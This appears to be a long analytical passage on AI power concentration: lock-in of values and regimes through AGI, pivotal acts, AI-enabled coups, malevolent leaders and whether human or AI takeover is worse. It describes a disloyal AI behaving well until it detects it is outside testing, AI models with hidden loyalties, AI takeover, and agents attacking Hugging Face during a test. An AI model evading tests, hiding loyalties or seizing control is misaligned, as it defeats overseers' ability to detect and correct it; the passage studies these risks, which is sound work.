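Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all supported Amodei's proposal. The 2017 emails had described two of them as possible AGI dictators. Kumari reports that Altman named loss of control and excessive concentration of power in one person or company as the two main risks of AI. By then the companies' leaders were publicly asking for restraint, but the two governments with the most power to impose it were not.

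Donald Trump opposed slowing down because he thought America must not lose its lead over China, and said that "whoever wins AI wins". In China, the state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology", in a passage that Alberto quotes. Amodei's own wording made this criticism easier. In a letter to the *Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci pointed out that the essay calls China authoritarian, a "grave danger" and "militarily existential", which fits poorly with inviting China to negotiate. He suggested starting from what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed to limit nuclear arms.

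Trump's remark amounts to the first assumption of *The Manhattan Trap*. If Chinese leaders believe it too, they have reason to race, to steal American research and to sabotage American projects, and they will take an offer to slow down together as a request to accept second place. The United States and China could still reach an agreement, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when each thought the other wanted to dominate the world. But both Cold War powers already had nuclear weapons by then, and neither expected the other to gain a decisive lead within a year or two.

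Any agreement between America and China would also leave out most of humanity. Kumari notes that if the two countries remain dominant, their decisions could determine how the rest of the world governs AI. A country such as India or Brazil would have no vote in an American AGI project, and would join an entente on terms others had written. It could refuse to sign a treaty, but under Yudkowsky's proposal the signatories might bomb any large data centre it then built.

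## Whether control gained through AI could become permanent

Several of these plans would let one company, country or coalition overrule everyone else, and most include little detail about how that control would end. The control is an existential risk only if AI could make it last.

### Values, rulers and institutions

*AGI and Lock-In* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) uses "lock-in" to mean the extreme persistence of some feature of the world. By its definition, nobody can tell before a lock-in event how some important feature of the future will turn out in the long run, but afterwards only a much smaller set of outcomes is realistically possible. Human extinction would be one such event. Another would be many independent groups setting off into space in different directions, if that made it permanently impossible to coordinate them.

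On this definition, values can keep changing after lock-in as long as they stay within the reduced range. The economist Robin Hanson's review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* uses the term more strictly, for the point at which the values that control actions stop changing. On Ord's definition, key aspects of the future become almost impossible to change, but whether a change is possible depends on who would make it. For example, a dictator might be able to resign but never do so. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025), in *Persistent Path-Dependence*, regards such cases as central, so he prefers to ask how far an event shifts the long-run future and for how long.

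It helps to ask separately whether values, a ruling group and an institution would last. Suppose a company uses its AI to set up a World Council that enforces a charter guaranteeing freedom of religion.

- The values could persist alone. The founders die and the council dissolves, but by then developers everywhere have trained their AIs to protect religious freedom, and those AIs train their successors to do the same.
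- The founders could persist alone. They live for ten thousand years, lose patience with religion, abolish the council and rule by decree.
- The council could persist alone. It keeps its seats, procedures and name, but new members reinterpret the charter until it permits only one religion.

In real cases, some values usually last and others don't. MacAskill points out that the US constitution has preserved some of its founders' liberal values, in modified form, for about two and a half centuries. It also originally protected slavery, but no longer does.

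MacAskill thinks it matters much more whether values persist than whether any person or regime does. If so, removing a tyrant achieves little when the successor wants the same things, and a permanent institution could be harmless if it lets people change their minds. Many people would welcome the lock-in of free elections, for example.

### How a dominant regime might preserve itself

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a dominant institution could make itself last for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. The paper assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, but it doesn't assume superintelligence. The final step of its argument also assumes that the institution already has uncontested military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's major powers have agreed to set it up. A successful pivotal act might leave an institution in roughly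 that position.

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that extreme stability is feasible but say much less about how likely it is. They allow that the right tools might take some time to develop after AGI arrives, that few people might want an institution they could not later change their minds about, and that most people might end up with similar values after enough thought. They also allow that stability might not take great effort, because it could come almost by default once people stopped dying and there was nothing left to invent.

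The regime would first have to preserve its values without corrupting them. Written records would not be enough, because they don't preserve the judgement needed to apply those values to new situations. For example, nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a dilemma created by new technology. A regime with AGI could store a whole mind and consult it, either an AI that has studied the founders' wishes in detail or a scan of a founder's brain running as software. It could correct random errors in the data by keeping several copies and using the majority reading. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of a particular error, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. Keeping copies on different continents would protect against fires and earthquakes. Finnveden has since noted that error correction does not help if a whole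 hard drive loses its magnetism, so the regime would need storage that does not age, or would have to keep copying the data onto new hardware.

The regime would then need servants that carry out those values faithfully. Today's rulers have to delegate to people, who have ambitions of their own. AGI could do all the essential work instead, if it were aligned. Aligning it would be easier for the regime than for a company in a race, because human-level systems would be enough and the regime could forbid competitors, which would let it use slow and expensive methods. The AI's values also would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, an AI that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction can disagree with its makers about a few borderline cases.

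Even a well-aligned AI's values might change as it learns. People seem to store their values as a tangle of habits and intuitions, which new experiences can alter, and AGI may be similar. The regime could keep an unaltered copy of the original AI and run it for important decisions. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution. The regime could also brief several copies of the original with the same facts in different orders, so that no single presentation determined the verdict. If an AI spent months on an engineering design, copies that had spent much less time on the design could supervise it, and each step would need their approval.

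Testing could miss a disloyal AI that behaved well until it saw something its testers couldn't fake, such as the factors of an enormous number that nobody knows how to factorise. The AI could check the factors by multiplying them, and would then know it was no longer in a test. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests supervising the AI whenever such an input appears, and reading its internal computations for signs of disloyalty. A frightened regime could go further and halt all technological progress, or forbid philosophy, which might let a doctrine that would collapse under examination last for a very long time.

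Finally, the regime would have to survive disasters and enemies. It could keep everything it needed in many places. An AI civilisation could run on nuclear power through the years of darkness after an asteroid impact, when crops would fail. To guard against rebels, the regime could assign a loyal AI to watch each person. In 2022, about $10 an hour could rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded that of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the world's output. But the price of computing has historically fallen between sixfold and 300-fold per decade, and AGI would probably make the world much richer.

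Finnveden and his co-authors doubt that a regime would need to watch everyone this closely. It might only have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a comparably powerful institution, or leaving for parts of space it did not control. MacAskill thinks a regime that could design its citizens' preferences might need no surveillance at all. The remaining threats in Finnveden's paper are alien civilisations and, in the very distant future, a shortage of usable energy.

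### What ended earlier regimes

The same paper lists four causes of past instability and discusses whether they would still operate. The first is foreign intervention. Hitler's Thousand-Year Reich lasted 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish invaders and their local allies destroyed it. Foreigners can also change a country by example. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that Soviet party members lost faith in communism partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

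A world government would have no foreigners to fear or envy, but AGI alone would not create one. Somebody would have to unite the world, by agreement or by force. A pivotal act that only stopped other AI projects would leave foreign governments in place, along with their armies and the example they set. The ruling group would then be much less secure than the one in the paper.

Rulers' deaths seem to affect a regime's ideology more than they limit how long individual rulers stay in power. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Anders Sandberg found that the average dictator would hold power for only four more years if nobody aged. Both could be right, because most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing, while a regime that survives its founder often changes course under the next leader.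 AGI might end succession by curing ageing or by replacing mortal rulers with software. MacAskill imagines Stalin making digital copies of himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with them.

Technological and social change has also undone old orders. The printing press helped to spread Protestantism, and farming, which brought people together in larger groups, favoured hierarchy over equality. Once society had discovered all the important technologies, no new inventions could cause such upheavals. Even before then, a dominant regime might have so many resources that no invention could help a weak faction to defeat it. This second possibility is less certain, because a centralised world could have a single weakness that a divided world would not. Finnveden and his co-authors worry most about cybersecurity here.

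AGI would change rebellion more than any other cause of a regime's fall. Every government so far has depended on soldiers, police and officials, and governments have fallen when enough of these people changed sides or stayed at home. An uprising against a regime with loyal AI soldiers would have to win without any defectors, and the regime might have more armed machines than there were rebels.

### The arithmetic of survival

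A regime with a constant yearly risk *r* of ending survives for *n* years with probability (1 − *r*)^*n*. With a yearly risk of 1%, it has a 37% chance of lasting 100 years but only a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000. To have a 90% chance of lasting a million years, it would need a yearly risk of about one in 9.5 million.

This is a very demanding standard. If the 1% came equally from the four causes above, a regime that eliminated three of them would still have only an 8% chance of lasting 1,000 years. Natural disasters alone might be enough to end a regime eventually. Ord puts the existential risk from them at about one in 10,000 per century, or one in a million per year. A regime facing only that risk would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. The argument for permanence therefore depends on an AI civilisation being much hardier than present-day humanity, as well as safe from rebels.

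But a regime's risk of ending need not stay constant. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", which a regime reaches if each period of power lets it secure a longer one. Leaders who were fairly sure of ten years in power might use them to secure the next twenty, and then use those to secure forty, so they would not need to know at the start how to rule for a million years. Suppose a regime has a 20% risk of ending in its first decade, and the risk halves every decade after that. Its chance of lasting forever is about 65%, whereas with a constant 20% risk per decade it would be certain to end eventually.

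Such a calculation assumes that risk can keep falling towards zero. If some danger always left a risk of one in 10,000 per year, the regime would have less than a 0.01% chance of lasting 100,000 years. But 100,000 years is far longer than recorded history, so the regime could fall well short of permanence and still be catastrophic for everyone who lived under it.

Nobody knows which kind of regime AGI would make possible. Someone might think there is a 10% chance that the methods in *AGI and Lock-in* work almost perfectly, and a 90% chance that a regime using them would still face a yearly risk of 1%. They should then give the regime about a 10% chance of lasting a million years. So a person can take permanence seriously without being confident that anyone could reduce the yearly risk to one in 9.5 million. *AGI and Lock-in* gives much better odds of feasibility. It argues that, setting aliens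 aside, a society that stays stable for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible.

### Reasons to doubt that it would last

The paper's least certain claim is that the AI would stay loyal. It reports no known credible objection to total stability, but acknowledges that its arguments do not rule out every source of drift. Taking a majority vote among many AIs removes random errors, but copies of one system will often make the same mistake at the same time. Comparing them with an untouched original helps only if the original can understand a world that may have changed beyond recognition. The regime could avoid this problem by keeping the world the same, but if it stopped technology too early it might never leave Earth, in which case it would end when Earth does.

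Philosophical inquiry might also lead a regime to change its values. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker would eventually reach, a regime that kept thinking could not hold on to false values indefinitely. Finnveden and his co-authors accept that this would make their claim false for institutions with philosophical ambitions. The claim would still apply to institutions that refused to investigate, which a tyrant would presumably be willing to do.

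The possibility that alignment fails makes a permanent human tyranny less likely, but it does not make the future much safer. If people cannot align AGI, or do not manage it in time, no human group will rule forever through AI that obeys it. But the authors expect that misaligned AI would then rule instead, and it could use many of the same methods to stay in power.

Holden Karnofsky later named lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series of essays arguing that AI could make this the most important century in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he identifies competition as the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Advanced technology could deal with ageing, population change, natural disasters and governments' limited ability to see what their subjects are doing, but it would not obviously stop one society from attacking another. Both sides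 would have digital soldiers, and each would have to keep adapting to the other.

Karnofsky gives several reasons why competition might end anyway. The first country with AI that automated research might get the equivalent of several centuries ahead and then take over. The major powers might divide up the galaxy and agree never to encroach on each other. Or settlements in space might be so easy to defend that nobody attacked them. MacAskill adds that two countries could make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AIs were bound to obey it. All of these are possible, but such a treaty would require people to read an AI's goals far more reliably than they can now. Karnofsky also says he is far from confident in his own account.

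Distance between settlements could also make control less permanent. A reader of *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* objected that settlements in different star systems could not communicate well enough to keep from drifting apart. *AGI and Lock-in* replies that they would not need to stay in touch if each expedition carried a perfect copy of the original values and a procedure for settling any differences when they met. This seems plausible if the values do not drift, but that is the least certain step in the paper's argument.

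Finally, nobody has ever observed such stability. *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls contentious the claim in MacAskill's earlier book that societies start out flexible and later become rigid. MacAskill answers that a roulette wheel is unpredictable while it spins, yet the ball always ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that a turbulent past is compatible with a settled future, but it gives no reason to think that history is like a roulette wheel. To support that, he has to rely on the list of causes of change that AGI might remove, and *AGI and Lock-in* does not claim that its list is complete. An unlisted cause with a one in 1,000 chance of ending a regime each year would end practically every regime within 10,000 years.

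On balance, the evidence supports a moderate view. The collapse of past regimes is weak evidence that tyrants who do not need human soldiers would fall. But the argument that their rule could last a million years rests on engineering claims about machines that nobody has built. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will happen, though he thinks they are likely enough, within the lifetimes of people alive today, to deserve a great deal of attention.

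### Would a pivotal act lead to lock-in?

Defenders of pivotal acts can accept most of this and still deny that it counts against such acts. A dominant group that could make its rule permanent could also choose not to. That was the idea behind the "stable period" in MIRI's (2017) outline. The act would stop people from building a lethal AGI and leave everything else undecided.

In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, Nate Soares (2022) defends this plan on moral grounds. He agrees with critics that a small group must not directly decide how the future goes. He writes that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals permanently 2,000 years ago, and that fixing today's would be another. He thinks the group should make the world safe and then hand the decision about the future to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He admits that the situation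 poses an "enormous moral hazard", but thinks people can avoid much of it by making no lasting decisions until the emergency is over.

Soares is fairly hopeful about this part of the plan, although he expects humanity to fail at alignment before it gets there. He argues that anyone competent and sane enough to end the danger without killing everyone would probably see why they should not impose their own opinions, and says all the serious alignment researchers he knows of are trying to avoid doing so. This is some evidence about researchers, but they might not be in charge. OpenAI's founders wanted AGI to benefit everyone, but within two years they were arguing about whether one of them could become a dictator. *On the prospects of longtermism*, a philosophical reply to MacAskill, accepts that values could lock in, but doubts that concern for the distant future would be one of them while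 people still favour themselves and those close to them.

One commenter objected that "There is no neutral procedure" for letting values develop. A worldwide vote, a council of scholars and an AI that works out what people would want if they knew more could all give different answers, and whoever chooses between them is already shaping the future. A defender replied that Soares wanted only that the operators not favour their own present values over other people's, or over those that people might reach with better understanding, and that he had not asked for a process free of all values. This makes the proposal coherent, but the operators still choose the process. If they pick the voters, the agenda and the closing date, they may largely determine the result.

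The more serious difficulty is that somebody has to maintain the stable period. If a group destroyed the world's AI chips and then disbanded, the period would last only until its rivals rebuilt them. That would be long enough if alignment researchers were nearly finished. Otherwise the group would have to destroy the chips again or monitor the factories, and it would stay in control for as long as the danger lasted.

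MacAskill explains why even well-meaning rulers might not give up power. Power helps people protect whatever they value, and they can always find someone worse who might take over. A liberal ruler and a fascist ruler may each think it reckless to risk being succeeded by the other. Their rule could become permanent without their planning it, because each extension can seem justified at the time. *AGI and Lock-in* adds that AGI could speed up history so much that rulers might need unusually stable institutions just to survive their natural lifetimes. Once they had built those institutions, making them last a thousand times longer might take little extra effort.

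An open society also has many opportunities to become a closed one, Karnofsky points out, and a few years under rulers who want lock-in could be enough to close it for good. If the custodians of the stable period had a 2% chance each year of deciding to make their control permanent, and could carry out the decision, the chance that they would do so would be 18% over ten years and 64% over fifty. MIRI's outline set no time limit on this period. Soares prefers a short period if that is enough, and thinks that aligned AIs or people running as software might do the necessary thinking quickly.

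### What might make the holder let go

Custodians could commit to giving up control on a set date. *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, lists explicitly temporary commitments as a way to keep humanity's options open. Republican Rome gave its early dictators six months, and for centuries they generally respected the limit. But Julius Caesar, who had a loyal army and no rivals strong enough to stop him, became dictator for life. A group whose army would never refuse an order could likewise ignore an expiry date that nothing else enforced.

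AI might make the date for giving up control binding. Its developers could build the system to stop obeying them after ten years, or to hand control to an elected body. Finnveden and his co-authors suggest that the ability to give AI chosen goals could solve commitment problems in general, since groups that distrust each other could jointly design a system to enforce their compromise. The methods that could keep a tyrant in power could therefore also remove one at a set date. But outsiders would have to insist on this before the act, while they could still withhold money, chips or permission, because afterwards the operators could retrain the system. An AI that ignores its operators after a fixed date also prevents them from correcting it if they chose the wrong date. If some laboratory was about to release a lethal AGI when the ten years ran out, the operators would be unable to stop it.

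Shared keys would make it harder for one person to seize the system. Suppose five governments each hold a key, and control lapses every year unless enough of them renew it. If four of the five must agree, and each has an independent 10% chance per year of wrongly refusing, the chance that control lapses by mistake is 8% each year and 57% over ten years. If only three must agree, the ten-year chance falls to about 8%, but any three governments can then keep themselves in power indefinitely. Rules that make it easier to end the group's control therefore also make it easier to end the system's protection by accident. The key-holders may also share the temptation to keep renewing, since control would make them the five most powerful governments in history.

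Outside inspectors could check that the AI had only the powers its owners had declared, and that the expiry date was really in the code. They would need to examine every military and police system, since one secret exception could be enough for a coup. They would also need to report to someone who could act on their findings. If a company had deleted the expiry date and could already defeat every army, exposing the deletion would not help people change their situation.

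These safeguards all work best if other people keep some independent power, but a group that wants to stop every unwilling rival has reason to take that power away. Limiting what the group controls could ease this conflict. An AI guard with authority only over advanced chips could leave taxes, religion, courts and elections to ordinary governments. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that preventing revolutions need not make people powerless, because an institution could resist every kind of change except those it endorses, such as change through voting. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, MacAskill similarly cites the American Constitutional Convention as a model for locking in a process of deliberation that allows experiments, rather than a particular outcome. But a guard strong enough to shut down a superpower's chip factories would still carry the moral hazard of any task-directed AGI, since its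 operators could give it other orders.

### If nobody takes control

Avoiding all central control would not necessarily keep the future open, because competition can also make an outcome permanent, even one that nobody chose and nobody can stop. Karnofsky describes a world in which digital beings control everything about their surroundings except each other. The most ambitious, hard-working and aggressive would tend to spread, until most of the galaxy belonged to beings that did little except gather resources. He says Hanson's criticism of his series implies a similar future, in which the population grows until nearly everyone has to work constantly to survive.

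A participant in the discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says that Hanson does not regard the future in his book *The Age of Em* as undesirable, although it would contain very little of what people value today. Others would consider such a future a permanent loss of most of what mattered, so for them leaving things to competition carries its own existential risk. Karnofsky thinks that keeping the future truly free and varied might require deliberate measures to protect it from both rulers and competition.

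Competition could also produce a ruler without any pivotal act. *How to Make the Future Better*, another essay in MacAskill's series, warns that one country or company might turn a temporary technological lead into permanent superiority by taking unclaimed resources elsewhere in the solar system. Space offers perhaps a billion times more energy than the sunlight that reaches Earth, so that country or company could outgrow everyone else without attacking anyone. If star systems later proved easy to defend, whoever settled them first might keep them forever.

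These dangers are a reason for some binding rules, but they do not show that one group should impose them. The essay suggests delaying large-scale mining and settlement of space, which governments could agree to while they still have comparable power. They would have to enforce the agreement, perhaps with AI, and decide when it should expire. But because no single government would start out in charge, each could refuse to renew the agreement without first overthrowing anyone.

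## Who would hold the control, and what they might do with it

How bad permanent control would be depends on who holds it and how they treat everyone else. It also depends on how they got it, because the way people win power partly determines what kind of person wins. Would-be rulers have so far needed thousands of other people to cooperate, and AI may remove that need.

### Why rulers have needed other people

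In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist politician, as chancellor of Germany. The army would not fire on the rebels, but civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused to pay him, and workers held a general strike that cut off the city's water and electricity. He gave up after four days. Soldiers can also refuse to help, as they did when hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991. Elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

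Anyone a plotter asks for help can expose the plot. If a coup needs 1,000 accomplices and each has an independent 1% chance of talking, the chance that they all keep quiet is about 0.004%. With 20 accomplices, it is 82%. AI that did the work of the other 980 would make secrecy much easier.

Rulers still need people to grow food, run power stations and pay taxes after they take power, so even a selfish ruler has some reason to keep most people healthy and reasonably content. If AI and robots did all this work, a general strike would do the ruler almost no harm, and people's welfare would depend on his goodwill.

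AI does office work much better than physical work, so officials will probably lose their power to obstruct before soldiers and electricians do. A group that seized power before AI could also do the physical work would still need people to maintain its chip factories and power lines, and those people could refuse.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

*AI-enabled coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, identifies three risk factors, one of which is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A president might replace officers and officials with AI systems that follow his personal orders even when they are illegal. He could do this openly, as a way to save money or modernise the army, and people might see the danger only when he gave an order that a human officer would have refused.

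Hidden loyalties are harder to notice. An AI could appear to serve the ministry that bought it while secretly favouring someone else, such as an executive at the company that built it. That person would not need to hold public office. Many institutions may use copies of the same few models, so one hidden loyalty could affect much of a government.

The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few people could use them to plan a takeover, break into computers or design weapons while everyone else had weaker AI. Competition makes exclusive access less likely, because companies make money by selling their best models. But a developer may have good reasons to keep a dangerous model from the public, and then only the developer can use it.

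A company preparing a pivotal act would have exclusive access to its AI by design. If the act was illegal, the AI would also have to obey its operators even when they told it to break the law, which is the loyalty a dictator would want from it. MIRI advises AGI projects to keep their research private. This makes sense as protection against theft, but it also leaves few outsiders able to notice if a project's leaders change their plans.

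### Is a plan to save the world different from a coup?

Obvious ways to tell the two apart include asking what the group says it wants, whether the act is legal, whether anyone can undo it, and who can hold the group to account. Two hypothetical cases show how much each question helps.

In one hypothetical case, a Californian AI company concludes that a rival is weeks away from releasing a lethal AGI. Without telling anyone, it disables the training computers of every other developer in the world, then announces that it will keep doing so until somebody solves alignment. In another, a parliament votes after a public debate to let its elected government disable data centres in three countries that have refused to join an AI treaty. The government has to report to a committee, and its authority lapses after two years unless parliament renews it.

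| | The company | The elected government |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | To prevent extinction | To prevent extinction |
| Legal authority | None | Valid at home, doubtful abroad |
| Reversibility | Only if the company agrees | The authority lapses, though the damage may take years to repair |
| Accountability | To courts and police, while they can still enforce their orders | To its own parliament and voters, but not to the people it attacks |

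The stated purpose is the same in both cases, and even if it differed, it would be a poor guide to what a group would do with control. Althaus and Baumann (2020) point out in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* that many dictators have portrayed themselves, often successfully, as selfless visionaries working for the greater good. Outsiders can't check whether a group is sincere, and a sincere group can change its mind.

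Legal authority is more informative, but people can use legal procedures to destroy a democracy. In March 1933 the German parliament gave Hitler's government the power to make laws without it for four years. By the time this power was due to expire, every other party was illegal, and a parliament of Hitler's supporters renewed the power. The invented government's two-year limit would be just as ineffective if its leaders first used their AI to get rid of the opposition.

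So the most important question is probably whether anyone outside the group could still stop it a year later. The company fails this test once it can defeat the police. It might leave every president and parliament in place, which would not be a coup in the usual sense, but it could overrule them all on AI and perhaps on anything else. The government passes the test at home as long as its soldiers and officials could refuse an order to use the system against its opponents, but its action abroad is closer to an act of war.

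Other countries might not wait to see which kind of group they were dealing with. Keep The Future Human's *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, a chapter of a longer essay against building AGI, warns that no existing institution could house such an AI without being attacked immediately. As in *Superintelligence Strategy*, rivals would have reason to attack whether or not the owner could control the AI. A good reputation would help the owner only if its adversaries believed it would still live up to that reputation after winning.

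A group could also end up in charge without attempting a coup or a rescue. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI "organically becomes" a de facto world government. Nobody would have announced a purpose or broken a law, but it would matter just as much who could still stop the project.

### Who tends to end up in charge

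People who reach the top of a powerful organisation usually wanted to get there. That alone doesn't make them bad, but some of the traits that make people want power also make them dangerous once they have it. Althaus and Baumann concentrate on what psychologists call the Dark Tetrad:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for personal gain, with little concern for morality.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration.
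- Psychopathy: callousness, boldness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: taking pleasure in other people's suffering.

These traits tend to occur together, and everyone has them to some degree. Plenty of people flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment. Althaus and Baumann use "malevolent" for the few people in whom at least some of the traits are very strong. They suspect that such people are overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, because narcissists and Machiavellians crave power and may be better at getting it.

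Even a rare trait can be fairly common among leaders. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of people are malevolent in this sense and that they are ten times as likely as others to seek and win control of a leading AI project. They would make up about 9% of those in control, and a group of five leaders would have a 38% chance of including at least one.

The historical evidence is suggestive but weak. Hitler, Stalin and Mao all seem to have had these traits, and all were responsible for millions of deaths. But it is hard to assess the personality of someone long dead, and historians may look harder for cruelty in leaders who did great harm. Extremist ideology and political instability may explain more of the harm than personality does. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge these problems and are only "somewhat confident" that malevolent leaders worsen broad dangers such as war and extremism. They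 also mention leaders such as Mikhail Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew, who rose within rather autocratic systems and governed comparatively well.

The most dangerous people are also the hardest to detect by screening. Psychologists mostly diagnose psychopathy in people who have committed crimes or whose lives have gone badly wrong. Someone who is cruel and manipulative but has good self-control may never come before a psychologist or a court. Most tests are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever person can lie in both. Althaus and Baumann therefore want researchers to develop measures that people cannot manipulate. *What is malevolence?*, a later article, adds that dark traits are compatible with moral convictions. A founder could sincerely believe in saving the world and still be among the people least fit to hold the power to do it.

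The decision to carry out a pivotal act would further narrow who ends up in control. Just as the unilateralist's curse favours the most optimistic actor, the executive who goes ahead is likely to be among those least troubled by overruling everyone else. That executive might have better information or unusual courage, but recklessness or ambition would lead to the same decision.

Power can also change people who started out decent. Subordinates learn to agree with a ruler who can ruin them, so he hears less and less about his mistakes. AI advisers might help if they were honest, but a ruler who disliked their advice could have them retrained.

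A careful founder could leave the system to a careless deputy or a cruel child, and Altman's testimony about Musk's children suggests that at least one set of founders discussed inheritance. Each succession could make a good government bad or a bad one better, but if rulers stopped ageing, everything would depend on the first choice. A group that trusts its current leader has some reason to prefer a ruler who doesn't age, although it might have good reason to regret this a century later.

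### Would a secure ruler have any reason to be cruel?

In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most of this worry is misplaced, because rulers mostly hurt people they fear or compete with. He gives the example of Xi Jinping, who he says put Uighurs in camps because he feared they would revolt. Alexander argues that nobody could revolt against someone who controlled a technological singularity, by which he means several thousand years of progress in a few years, so the camps would have no purpose. There would also be so much wealth that people wouldn't need to fight over it. A ruler could let everyone enjoy it and enforce a few basic rules, such as a ban on punching people.

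He adds that the argument works only if the ruler isn't "actively a sadist", and admits that much depends on this condition. He thinks Xi, Joe Biden and Mark Zuckerberg would all meet it. Some ideologues and terrible people would not, but he considers them far from the cutting edge of AI. He concludes that the choice among ordinary leaders doesn't matter enough to justify a greater risk of extinction.

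A ruler with absolute power would not necessarily be extremely cruel. Many historical atrocities served a purpose, such as crushing rebels or taking land, and a ruler with nothing to gain from them would probably commit fewer. But some cruelty continues after the danger is over. After the attempt on his life in July 1944, Hitler had plotters hanged with piano wire and their deaths filmed. According to his minister Albert Speer, whom Althaus and Baumann cite, he loved the film and watched it repeatedly.

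Even a ruler who no longer felt threatened might persecute people because he believed that heretics deserve punishment or that a certain group is subhuman, and his wealth would make the persecution easier to afford. A new ruler would also have more to fear than almost any ruler before him in the months before his AI had disarmed every army, and he could do a great deal of harm in that time.

Alexander's reassurance is therefore about typical rulers. An average tyrant might well be tolerable, but people under a permanent regime can't replace one who is worse than average.

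### Would human rule be better than AI rule?

Many supporters of a pivotal act assume that almost any human ruler would be better than a misaligned AI. Davidson (2025) tentatively leans toward the opposite view in a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*.

Davidson starts by comparing how people and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and people still learn that they can get away with both. Developers reward AI for being helpful and honest, and can watch its behaviour and reasoning more closely than any parent can watch a child. He thinks this has made current AI systems nicer, more patient and less selfish than most people, and he expects future ones to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would.

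But the comparison should be between the humans and AIs that would actually take over, and this favours humans. People know roughly how much human values vary, whereas an AI's values could turn out very strange. Suppose, for illustration, that human values score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and AI values score 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 3, where higher is better. If only those who score below −1 seize power, the average human who does so scores about −1.5 and the average AI about −2.8, even though AIs in general score higher.

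Davidson thinks this model is too pessimistic about AI, because seizing power doesn't depend mainly on having bad goals. An AI with excellent goals might still take over if it had no respect for the law or human oversight. If developers failed to make an AI accept correction, that would be strong evidence that it was uncooperative, but only moderate evidence that its other values were bad. He also doubts that those values would be alien, because he thinks the world divides naturally into concepts that both people and AI learn, and that people will try hard, and largely manage, to give AI goals that are good by human standards.

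Humans who would seize power are more likely than the average person to be vengeful or sadistic, and developers have no reason to train those traits into an AI. Davidson agrees with Alexander that a secure ruler would have less practical reason to mistreat people, but he puts a lot of weight on competence. An AI that could take over the world would presumably be too clever to blunder into a catastrophic exchange of threats, while a human ruler might ignore good advice and do so.

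He describes the main weakness in his case himself. Developers increasingly train AI on long, automatically graded tasks, which may give it drives such as making constant progress or avoiding anything the task does not strictly require. An AI ruler with such drives might waste most of the future on things that no human being values. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a test resemble such an AI more than a kind and patient assistant, though one incident is weak evidence of what an AI would want in the long run.

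A LessWrong commenter on Davidson's *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* had discussed the question with colleagues at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent extreme suffering. The commenter recalled that several people had already considered it and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. The commenter also noticed that readers were treating the title's "might" as "will". Which takeover would be worse depends largely on what the AI would value. Someone who agrees with Bensinger that nearly any goal would lead an AI to kill everyone should prefer almost any human ruler who is not a sadist. Davidson expects the AI's goals to be recognisable and broadly good by human standards, so he has much less reason to prefer a human ruler.

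In practice, the danger of people using AI to seize power is hard to separate from the danger of AI seizing it for itself. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argued that anyone who attempted a coup with AI would also make it very easy for a misaligned system to take over. The plotters would have to trust the AI with the takeover, and they could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter granted that a *successful* human coup would be evidence that alignment was working, because the AI had handed the power back, but nobody would have that evidence before the attempt. A coup mostly reduces the chance that nobody takes over, a possibility left out when human takeover is compared only with AI takeover.

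### One AGI project or several?

If so much depends on who is in charge, governments might want a say in how many groups get close to AGI. Some writers on AI policy would merge all Western development into one national or allied project. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson say they think the answer is very unclear, but their best guess is that one project would be worse because it would concentrate power.

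A merger would reduce racing between Western companies, though perhaps not by much. Regulators could restrain separate companies, and competition sometimes makes products safer, since companies examine each other's systems and want to look more responsible than their rivals. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might get further ahead, which would allow it to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own projects, and American politicians who had created a project to beat China might refuse to let it pause.

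A single project could also be either more or less secure than separate companies. It would have fewer security systems to defend and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target and provoke more serious attacks. If it grew bigger than all the separate companies combined, it might have more employees and buildings to protect than they did.

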